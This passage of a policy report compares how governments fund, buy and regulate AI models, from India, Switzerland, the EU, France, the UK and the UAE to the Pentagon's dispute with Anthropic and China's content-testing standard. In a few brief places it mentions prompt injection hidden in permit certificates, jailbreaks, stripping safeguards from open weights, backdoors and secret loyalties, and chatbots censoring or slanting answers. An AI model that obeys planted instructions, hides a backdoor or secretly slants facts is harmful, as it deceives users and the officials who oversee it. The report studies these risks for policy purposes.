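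The review supports one defense of the mission, that its models are too weak to be dangerous. Sarvam's larger model scored 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7. But no Indian developer in the review had published a result on any cybersecurity test, so an official using this defense would have to assume that the models are weak at hacking.

Agarwal and Jain want the government to evaluate the programs it funds partly on how openly developers publish test results. The mission could easily extend this to safety by adding refusal rates to the list of results to publish.

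### Safety research under the same mission

The "Safe & Trusted AI" branch funds research separately. A government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, listed eight projects on themes including machine unlearning (making a model forget selected data), bias, privacy and algorithm auditing. *Government launches second round of EoI for Indian organisations* lists five themes for a later round: watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk management, deepfake detection and stress testing.

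Stress testing is the clearest link between this research and the national models. The mission asked for tools that test AI under hostile prompts and unfamiliar data, and officials told the model developers to stress-test their work. But the public terms don't require a funded model to pass tests run with these tools. Neither Sarvam's account of its training nor BharatGen's documentation for Param2 mentions using one. The mission invited proposals for stress-testing tools in October 2025, a month after it announced the last eight developers, so there was little time for the tools to influence the models released in February 2026.

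The two branches could still work together, because Param2 needs testing and the researchers need models to test. India also has a safety institute that could do the evaluations.

### The Indian Navy's specification

The Indian Navy has asked for much more than the ministry did. *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, a challenge from the defense ministry's innovation program, iDEX, calls for a model that handles text, images, sound and sensor data. The required work includes guardrails, evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring of the system's behavior.

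The control requirements are even stricter. The Navy will own all the code, training data and weights. The model must work with no outside connection, and naval staff must learn to retrain it without the supplier. The model's planned uses include autonomous operations and swarm coordination.

The Navy's request fits the argument that a state pays for safeguards when it would bear the harm itself. A faulty model on a warship endangers the Navy's own sailors, whereas an unsafe public model mostly harms other people. The request is also modest evidence against the idea that buyers don't know how to ask for such work, since the Navy did so in a few words. But the published summary sets no pass mark, and staff who can retrain the model can also remove its guardrails. The Navy plans to get the computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, whose call for proposals does not require red-teaming.

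### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to serve the public interest. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) present it in *Apertus* as an open and legally compliant model for the world's languages, and their advisers included two people from a Swiss law firm. The training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

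The team dealt with consent before training:

1. They used only text that was openly available.
2. They checked website owners' robots.txt files, which tell automated programs what they may collect. If an owner had opted out of AI crawling, the team removed the site's pages, including copies collected before the owner opted out.
3. They filtered out toxic text and personal information such as email addresses.

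The second step goes further than most opt-outs, which affect only future collection. It is still weaker than asking permission, because an owner who has never heard of robots.txt counts as willing, and an author can't opt out copies of their work that other people have posted.

To stop Apertus from reciting its training text, the team changed how it learns. A language model normally learns by predicting each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it, and the training process penalizes it for poor predictions. Apertus used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the penalty:

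loss = −Σ gᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) ÷ Σ gᵢ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ, and gᵢ is 0 for skipped tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the skipped tokens but never learns to predict them in that place. The skipped tokens are chosen by a formula based on the preceding text, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time.

A passage of 500 tokens has about 10 gaps. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one, it would recite the whole passage correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. Real gaps vary in difficulty, since some words are obvious from context. The method also works less well on near-copies, because a small change in wording can move the gaps and let the model learn a token that it missed in another copy.

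Goldfish loss protects authors and people whose details appear in the training data. It does little to prevent misuse, because a model can learn how to carry out an attack without memorizing any page that describes one.

The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide the model's values, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages. For contested questions, they used another AI model to score possible answers against the charter and trained Apertus to favor those that scored well. Anyone can read and dispute the charter, which isn't possible with Sarvam's internal specification. But a high score shows only that the grading model rated an answer as consistent with the charter, not that Apertus will follow the charter when a user tries to get around it.

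The Apertus team also ran standard tests for bias, toxic language and harmful requests, including HarmBench, which the Jais team in Abu Dhabi used. These tests cover only what a model writes, so they would not reveal whether an agent built on Apertus can carry out a cyberattack, the area where K2-Horizon did worst.

### What full openness gains and gives up

The Apertus team released the model's weights, training code, data preparation scripts, and intermediate versions, which is much more than most "open" models provide. Outside researchers can rebuild the training data and check whether the opt-outs worked, or look for text planted to create a hidden weakness. If Apertus gives a strange answer about a minority, they can search for the passages that may have caused it. A government that wants to look for secret loyalties in a model, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, would find this much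 easier with Apertus than with a closed model.

Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. Lu and colleagues, who include a lead developer of Apertus, list malicious fine-tuning and illegal use among the risks of openness. They also warn that a country gives up a competitive advantage when it publishes its training data. A closed model avoids these problems, but its owner has to find and fix every flaw without outside help.

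Publishing a model's weights lets others remove its safeguards, but inspecting the model thoroughly requires its training data and code. Sarvam released its weights but not its full training data, so it took on most of the risk of an open release and got only part of the safety benefit. A state that has already decided to publish a model's weights therefore has a good safety reason to publish the data as well, unless the data is dangerous or private.

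Leaving detailed weapons knowledge out of the training data is a safeguard that partly survives publication of the model. Nobody can recover the knowledge with a clever prompt, so an attacker has to find the material and train it back in. Apertus's developers filtered its training data for toxicity and privacy. A similar process could remove weapons knowledge, and outsiders could check that it had worked.

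### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is the European Union's closest equivalent to a national model program. It started in February 2025 as a consortium of 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centers, led by Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. The total is about a third of BharatGen's grant, and the consortium has to cover all 24 official EU languages and several others.

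The partners promised to release their models, software and documentation, and to work within EU law. They said this would keep the models aligned with European values. Alignment here means legal and cultural fit, and the announcement included no pass-or-fail test for it. The AI Act makes the legal part somewhat more concrete.

A consortium also makes responsibility harder to assign. Apertus has a small group of institutions behind it, whereas 20 partners in many countries have to agree on what OpenEuroLLM's models should refuse. They may find it easier to agree on translation quality than on a policy about, say, abortion or the history of a war. (This is an inference from the structure of the project, and the partners have not said that it happened.)

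### State contracts with Mistral

Governments that buy from Mistral get a finished product and a supplier subject to European law. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models, software and engineers. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the systems run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry presented the arrangement as a way to keep control of its data and technology.

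In November 2025, France and Germany announced a separate partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI to public administration. Lu and colleagues report that European data centers will host the whole system and a board of European nationals will oversee it. As in the EU's cloud tender, these conditions concern location and nationality. They don't require the board to ask how often the assistant obeys harmful requests, though it could choose to.

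| Program | Data | Openness | Language | Control | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Open web text without opted-out sites | Weights, code and data scripts | Over 1,800 languages | Anyone with a copy can run and change it | Charter, filters, standard written tests |
| OpenEuroLLM | Must comply with EU law | Models, software and documentation | All official EU languages | European consortium | Legal compliance and European values |
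| French armed forces and Mistral | Under French control | Contract not public | No public requirement | French infrastructure, managed by a defense agency | No public test |
| France and Germany with Mistral and SAP | European data centers | No public requirement | No public requirement | Board of European nationals | No public test |

The safety column for Mistral's contracts is empty, but this is weak evidence of neglect because armed forces rarely publish their tests, and the French ministry may well run some. Still, Pistillo and Stix's point about secret models applies to France too. If the ministry fine-tunes a model on defense data and keeps it on closed networks, only the ministry can require tests for deception or resistance to shutdown.

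### The UK's Sovereign AI Fund

The British government buys shares in AI companies instead of ordering a national model. Its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company. It also offers up to a million hours on public AI chips and faster visas for staff. By July it had backed four companies, none of which is building a British equivalent of ChatGPT. They work on computing infrastructure, drug discovery, new materials and AI that learns without imitating human data. The fund's stated aims are domestic capability, less reliance on foreign suppliers and a competitive industry. They do not include safety, and the fund has not published a safety test that companies must pass to get money. Creative industries have pressed it to back only companies that respect copyright. A safety condition would matter most for Ineffable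 Intelligence, the company whose AI learns for itself, because a system that does not start from human examples may find solutions its developers neither expected nor wanted. In September the fund added a scheme to make the government a better customer for British AI companies. The scheme lets the government set conditions more directly, since a ministry can specify how a product must behave more easily than a minority shareholder can.

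### From stated values to tests

Each of these governments or developers named values for its models, but some of those values are easier to check than others. "European values" and India's "ethical AI principles" are too general for a tester to mark an answer right or wrong. Sarvam's specification may be precise enough, but only Sarvam can use it. The Swiss charter is public, so someone outside the project could write difficult questions, grade the model's answers against the charter and publish the results.

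India's instructions on bias are nearly testable, because officials named the subjects and *BharatBBQ* shows that researchers can measure stereotypes in several Indian languages. The mission would still have to set a passing score and consequences for developers that miss it. The IndiaAI call is less specific about misuse and does not name the kinds of harm a model must refuse to assist.

The models also differ in ways that the funding terms do not explain. Sarvam and BharatGen answered the same call, which left the choice of safeguards to the developers. Sarvam trained its models against jailbreaks, while BharatGen released a model with no guardrails. Sarvam runs its larger model in its own public assistant, Indus, so embarrassing outputs would hurt it directly. BharatGen passes its models to other organizations to finish. Each developer roughly followed its own incentives.

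## Terms agreed with foreign AI suppliers

India's developers largely chose their own safeguards because the government that funded them asked for little. A company that sells a customized model to a foreign government already has its own rules, some of which restrict governments. Its home government can also forbid the sale.

### The Emirati ChatGPT

Through its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI offers to help governments build domestic data centers and to give their citizens a customized ChatGPT. It runs the program in coordination with the US government and contrasts it with authoritarian uses of AI. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's announcement of the partnership, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, nevertheless calls the program "rooted in democratic values". The deal included a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and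 Emirati investment in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States.

In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published by the news site Semafor on February 6, Albergotti (2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him it was for the Emirati government's use. One anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single account of what the buyer wanted does not show that OpenAI agreed, since the companies were still working out the details.

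G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and by February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion. The Emirates therefore had more leverage over OpenAI than a typical buyer, though Albergotti doesn't report that the country used its investment to press for the political line.

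OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model for the Emirates because training a new one would have cost too much. It would use post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds after it has learned from large amounts of text. For a local dialect, this can mean drawing out language the model has already learned. Judging from the method, a political line added the same way would probably change the model's usual responses without erasing what it had learned, so if the original training text included critical reporting about the monarchy, a user might still retrieve it with a jailbreak. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because dissidents can spread open models that run on a phone.

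The public in the Emirates would keep the global version of ChatGPT. In that version, OpenAI planned to restrict content that Emirati law prohibits and to tell users when a restriction applied. The government's version might have its own content restrictions. Whether its users would get the same notices depends on which of OpenAI's promises cover that version.

### What became of the Emirati version

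The public record does not show whether OpenAI finished the government's ChatGPT. On November 2, 2026, Altman and Abu Dhabi's crown prince attended the signing of four agreements. The state news agency's account, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), mentions neither a customized ChatGPT nor a political line. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reported that the government's partnership with OpenAI had begun early in the year, around the time of Albergotti's story. The timing alone doesn't show that the two projects are connected.

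The government agreement covers narrower work. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its policies and regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. The first pilot already handles food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). These safeguards help protect against wrongly refused permits. They would help less if an importer hid instructions to the AI in a certificate, especially if busy officials approve whatever the system suggests. Hidden instructions of this kind often worked on the Emirati model K2-Horizon.

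Another agreement runs for five years and provides OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools through Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. Inception42 also helps make the Arabic model Jais, so the UAE is building national models and buying American ones through the same company.

OpenAI started storing Emirati customers' data in the UAE in November 2025 and later began running its models on chips in data centers there, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. This goes further than ordinary data localization because prompts don't have to leave the country for the model to answer them, but OpenAI still controls the models.

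### Red lines and consumer promises

OpenAI published its localization policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) on the same day as Albergotti's story. The company bases the policy on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains two sets of commitments that are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including OpenAI for Countries, according to the localization policy. Its models should never help with severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises to protect users' privacy and not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life.

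OpenAI makes further promises only for products that it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT:

- People can easily get trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- Localization can change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts.
- If OpenAI leaves something out for legal reasons, the answer indicates what kind of information is missing and why. It also identifies anything OpenAI has added.

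The Model Spec encourages developers who build on OpenAI's models, and organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT, to follow these additional principles but does not require them to. OpenAI reasons that the principles may not make sense in every case and that people can always use the consumer product instead. That alternative is less useful to someone whose pension claim or permit depends on the government's assistant.

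A ChatGPT made for the Emirati government would most likely count as a product for an organization, not for consumers. The bans on persecution and mass surveillance would then apply, but the promises to keep facts balanced and disclose omissions would not. This is an inference from the published categories, and the contract could be stricter. If OpenAI instead offered this version directly to Emirati citizens, the consumer promises would apply, and a slant that changed the balance of facts would break them.

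Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should follow "root" rules first, then OpenAI's "system" rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines, which context can override, rank below all of these. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which explicit instructions can override. If a ministry, acting as the developer, tells its assistant to defend the government's position on a border dispute, the assistant should generally do so. It should refuse an instruction to compile a list of people to persecute, because no customer can override a root rule.

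Some political instructions could still cross a red line. An assistant that openly gives civil servants the official position is probably acceptable, but one that secretly steers millions of citizens toward it looks like large-scale manipulation. The red-line text does not define the boundary between the two. Its application to surveillance could also be disputed, since an official who wants a list of critics could describe the job as a routine search of one ministry's messages.

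Even the consumer promises contain an exception that governments can use. The October 2025 version bars localization from overriding its more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance", and a government, unlike a private customer, can change the law. The Emirates could therefore require the consumer ChatGPT to leave out a subject by banning that subject, and the user's main protection would be a notice that something was missing.

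OpenAI wrote all of these rules and can revise them. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. A citizen of Abu Dhabi has no obvious way to find out whether a government system has crossed a red line, or to make OpenAI act if it has.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the red-line principles had not changed and that the order of authority was fundamentally the same. The consumer promises were under the red-line heading in the October 2025 version, so they presumably survived too.

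Some of the changes matter to a state that uses AI agents. OpenAI added a section instructing models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs of misalignment, which a purchasing state could itself want. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a customer can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, although according to the AI model he consulted, it didn't change much in practice. An agency in a hurry might override the rule to have its agents report less about what they changed.

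### The Estonian pilot

The localization policy gives one example, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This version is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions. Estonia was also among the first countries in Education for Countries, a program that OpenAI (2026) launched in January. The program starts with research partnerships to measure how the tools affect learning, and OpenAI also trains teachers.

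Estonia seems to want help with teaching, while one source says the Emirates wanted a political line. The published rules don't show that Estonia gets stronger guarantees. ChatGPT Edu is an organization's subscription, so the promises about balance and disclosed omissions are probably optional there too (again an inference). An Estonian ministry that wanted slanted history lessons would face the same red lines as Abu Dhabi and have about the same freedom within them. The UAE is also in the education program.

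Estonia's students have protections that users of a government's internal assistant lack. The Model Spec includes extra safeguards for users under 18, which customers can't override. Students can also show a strange answer to a parent, teacher or journalist, whereas few people outside a security ministry will ever see a slanted answer from its internal assistant.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

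The hardest-fought public dispute over an AI supplier's limits was between the Pentagon and a US company. It shows what can happen when a powerful state wants a limit removed and the seller refuses.

Anthropic was one of the four companies with Pentagon prototype agreements, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic excluded mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The exclusions conflicted with Defense Secretary Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In late February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of February 27 to drop them.

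Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26. He thought autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said today's models are not reliable enough to run them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An analyst can use these records to study a few people, but AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, at enormous scale.

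The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operated without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to letting a company decide how the military could use a tool it had bought. Elected governments and courts are supposed to set the limits on military force, and a commander can't easily plan around how a vendor will interpret its own terms.

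If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about which uses to allow than about who should decide. The difference still mattered in practice. Buying location records in bulk may be lawful, and if so, an "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon run Claude on those records, while Anthropic's exclusion might forbid it. The Pentagon offered compromise wording late in the talks, but Anthropic said the accompanying legal language would let the department disregard the safeguards whenever it wanted.

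Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. He had threatened as well to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic endangered it. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation after the deadline passed.

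### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, limits that sound much like those the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic. But the published wording allowed all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Critics said this left a gap in the limits on surveillance. OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

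OpenAI also kept technical control. It would run the models from its own cloud, keep its safety systems in place and involve employees with security clearances. These measures may restrain a customer more than a disputed phrase in a contract, since a filter takes effect before any legal dispute. But they depend on OpenAI's willingness to use them against a major customer, and outsiders can't see whether it does.

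The surveillance limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated covered only domestic surveillance, so neither protects foreigners. The red line in OpenAI's Model Spec is broader, because it bans help with mass surveillance in every deployment and does not mention nationality. A government negotiating with OpenAI could reasonably ask whether it will get that general principle or a clause that protects only some people.

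### The court cases

Anthropic sued in March 2026. The government had relied on two statutes for the supply chain designation, so the dispute went to two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. The government appealed.

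On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to keep working with other agencies. As of April, neither court had made a final ruling on whether the designations were lawful.

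In the litigation, the US government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no such access once the model was running on the government's systems. Foreign buyers also worry that a supplier could disable or alter a model they depend on, and they have less power over American companies than the US military does.

### The June withdrawal

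Less than four months after the Pentagon's deadline, the Commerce Department's export order took Anthropic's best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for almost three weeks, so foreign customers lost access for a reason unrelated to any contract. OpenAI also faced pressure that month. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that the company had agreed to give the US government a preview of its latest models.

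A supplier's red lines and an export order both limit a foreign buyer, but they protect different people. A ban on mass surveillance is meant to protect the people a ministry might watch. The export order let the US government decide who could use the models, and it cut off pension offices and hospitals as well as anyone planning an attack. A foreign government can choose a supplier partly for its red lines, but buying from any leading American supplier exposes it to US export controls.

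Running the model inside the country may not keep it available. Abu Dhabi's officials use OpenAI models hosted in Emirati data centers, but OpenAI provides the service and would have to obey an order like the one Anthropic received. Washington has not issued such an order for these services, so this too is an inference. Only a disconnected copy that the buyer could run without the supplier would reliably keep working.

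Governments abroad took the episode mainly as a warning about dependence, according to the Stanford workshop memo. Abu Dhabi still accepted a five-year agreement for American models less than five months later. The Emirates can fall back on Falcon, Jais and K2, so a country with no models of its own would take a larger risk with such an agreement.

### Who supplied the safeguards

| Safeguard | Who supplied it | Could the buyer remove it? |
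|---|---|---|
| Ban on persecution and mass surveillance in OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | Not by instruction; it would have to persuade OpenAI or switch supplier |
| Objective answers in a version for a government | OpenAI, as a default | Probably, by explicit instruction |
| Extra protection for Estonian students under 18 | OpenAI | No |
| Traceable permit checks and final decisions by Abu Dhabi officials | Abu Dhabi's program, with OpenAI | Probably, since Abu Dhabi leads and governs it |
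| Anthropic's exclusions on surveillance and weapons | Anthropic | The Pentagon failed to remove them, then moved to another supplier |
| Limits in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | OpenAI, in negotiation with the Pentagon | Not alone, but it could dispute what they mean |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | No |

The strictest limits on a state's own conduct came from sellers. This fits the third prediction, that such limits would come from outside the purchasing ministry and that a ministry with other suppliers would try to remove them. The Pentagon could be tough with Anthropic because it also had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. But it accepted some limits from OpenAI, so it may have objected mainly to giving a supplier a veto.

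Abu Dhabi's permit checks are a partial exception, because the government announced safeguards on its own officials' use of AI. These safeguards cover routine administration, where the government benefits from fewer mistakes. Neither that announcement nor the published parts of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement set a minimum score for tests of deception or resistance to shutdown.

A seller's safeguard covers only the seller's own model. If OpenAI's models refused to help an Emirati ministry find its critics, the ministry could try the same search with K2-Horizon, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

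## Government rules on what models may say

OpenAI lets local law override its promise to present facts in a balanced way, so a country's speech rules can affect foreign chatbots as well as national ones. China has written the most detailed speech rules for AI. It defines a safe model as one that is loyal to the political system and avoids pornography and discrimination, and developers must test for all three.

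### China's content duties

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Anyone who provides or uses such a service must adhere to "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the domestic public. This exemption probably covers a ministry's internal assistant, in which case the measures would not restrict what officials can ask it for.

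In China, companies must file a generative AI service with the internet regulator if it could shape public opinion or mobilize people. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services by October 31, 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. They had registered another 955 applications, which run on already filed models, with local offices instead.

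These duties apply whether or not the state paid for the model. China can therefore exert political control over public chatbots without buying any, and the lack of a content clause in a Chinese funding contract would not mean that the state was indifferent to content.

### The required tests

Developers test their services against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

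| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 100 |
| Personal rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial answers | 40 |

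These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the full set must contain at least 2,000, so developers have some choice about what else to test.

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism or social instability. The entries for "false and harmful information" and other illegal content are broad enough to cover politics too. A regulator in a democracy would also recognize most of the rest as harms, including every kind of discrimination on the list.

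The assessment of a model's answers has three main parts:

1. **Risky prompts.** Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the main set. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.
2. **Questions the model must refuse.** The developer writes at least 500, covering the values and discrimination groups. Testers try at least 300, and the model must refuse 95% of them.
3. **Questions the model must answer.** Another set of at least 500 covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

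The third part means a developer cannot pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The chatbot has to discuss China's political system without harming the national image. Counting refusals therefore underestimates how much the rules influence what users read.

Political questions count for more in the refusal test than in the main test. Suppose a developer writes the smallest question sets allowed, and its model fails every question on the three plainly political risks but no others. Those questions make up 150 of the 2,000 in the main set, so the model would still score about 92.5% and pass. They make up at least 60 of the 500 in the refusal set, or 12%, so the model would fail that test.

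Companies may have prepared much larger sets of test questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, whose sources said the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set was political. Euronews (2024) reported that officials also tested models themselves, including with questions about President Xi Jinping. Both accounts predate the current standard, so practice may have changed.

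The 31 risks don't specifically include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that deceives its operators. A developer could put weapons questions under terrorism or national security, but the list doesn't require this. This fits the second prediction, that rules on political content would be more specific than rules on catastrophic misuse, although China could regulate such misuse elsewhere. The standard has one requirement related to alignment, which is that developers regularly check for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. These checks might uncover the kind of secret loyalty that worries Davidson and colleagues.

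The standard also requires providers to screen what users type and to announce that they will take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who repeatedly enters "illegal or unhealthy" information. Account monitoring is a common safeguard against misuse, but under this standard it can flag users who ask about a banned protest as well as those who ask how to make a bomb.

CSET, which published the English translation of the standard, doubts how far China can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

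### Vietnam, Thailand, Russia and Belarus

Other governments have said less about how they expect models to behave. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, an annual review by the American democracy group Freedom House, reports that Vietnam's AI rules, like China's, require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics. The rules cover both foreign and domestic developers, according to Just Security. Vietnam also imprisons people for criticizing the government online, so a developer there has reasons for caution beyond any test of its model.

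Thailand's general speech laws could have a similar effect. Insulting the king or certain members of his family is punishable by three to 15 years in prison. In early 2025 the country's science agency released Pathumma LLM, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". A developer could reasonably fear prosecution if the model's output insulted the king, and could train it to avoid the royal family altogether. Just Security expects that Thai speech restrictions "will likely" enter AI systems made by companies that give in to government pressure. That forecast does not show how Pathumma answers questions about the monarchy.

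In June 2025, Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". That phrase gives a tester almost nothing to measure. Freedom House is concerned mainly because both governments have used the same justification to restrict access to the global internet. Russia has since gone further, with rules from November 2025 that let its communications regulator impose censorship against "external information influences", according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the 2026 edition of the Freedom House review.

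A national model could become more influential when a government cuts people off from other sources. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. In February 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked the country, Iran began a shutdown that kept most of the population offline for about 88 days. If the platform is available during the next shutdown, Iranians may have few ways to check its answers. (This is an inference, and there is no evidence here that the platform ran during the last one.)

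### Audits of Chinese chatbots

Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes an experiment that this media research lab published in November 2025. The researchers asked China's DeepSeek, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about five situations that Chinese workers might face:

- learning their basic rights in an electronics factory in Guangdong
- dealing with "996" overtime (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) at a technology company
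- organizing collective action at work
- understanding the 2018 Jasic case, in which police arrested workers who tried to form an independent union
- coordinating a protest by delivery drivers over the messaging app WeChat

When the researchers asked DeepSeek how to strike, it began to answer, then deleted the text and suggested changing the subject. When they asked about "collective pressure actions," it gave detailed advice on finding allies, agreeing on demands and protecting representatives from retaliation. It also supplied, unprompted, the addresses and phone numbers of labor offices in Hangzhou.

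ChatGPT discussed unions freely but gave worse practical help. It suggested contacting Yirenping, which had closed years earlier, and China Labor Watch, which works from abroad. Gazzetta warns that trying to reach such groups could draw the authorities' attention. Gemini explained the Jasic case clearly but kept telling workers to consult a lawyer, which many can't afford.

The experiment shows that DeepSeek withheld information it had, but it doesn't show how often, because Gazzetta published no refusal counts and DeepSeek sometimes responded differently to the same question.

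In a larger study, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 politically sensitive questions and repeated the experiment more than 100 times, according to Intelligibberish's *The Invisible Censor* (2026). BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused. The questions included ones about Taiwan's status, ethnic minorities and well-known democracy activists, Euronews (2026) reported.

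The Chinese models also made more mistakes. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) puts DeepSeek's rate of inaccurate answers at 22%, compared with at most 10% for the Western models. The study appeared in February 2026 but tested models that were already old, so its numbers may not hold for current ones. Even so, the wide range among the Chinese models suggests that developers under the same national rules make quite different choices. A chatbot can also answer with the official line, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove openness.

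Researchers disagree about whether switching languages helps users avoid censored answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. But *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found a difference between the two Chinese scripts. It tested the most popular models, including ChatGPT, and they gave more opinionated answers to prompts in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than to prompts in the Simplified characters used on the mainland.

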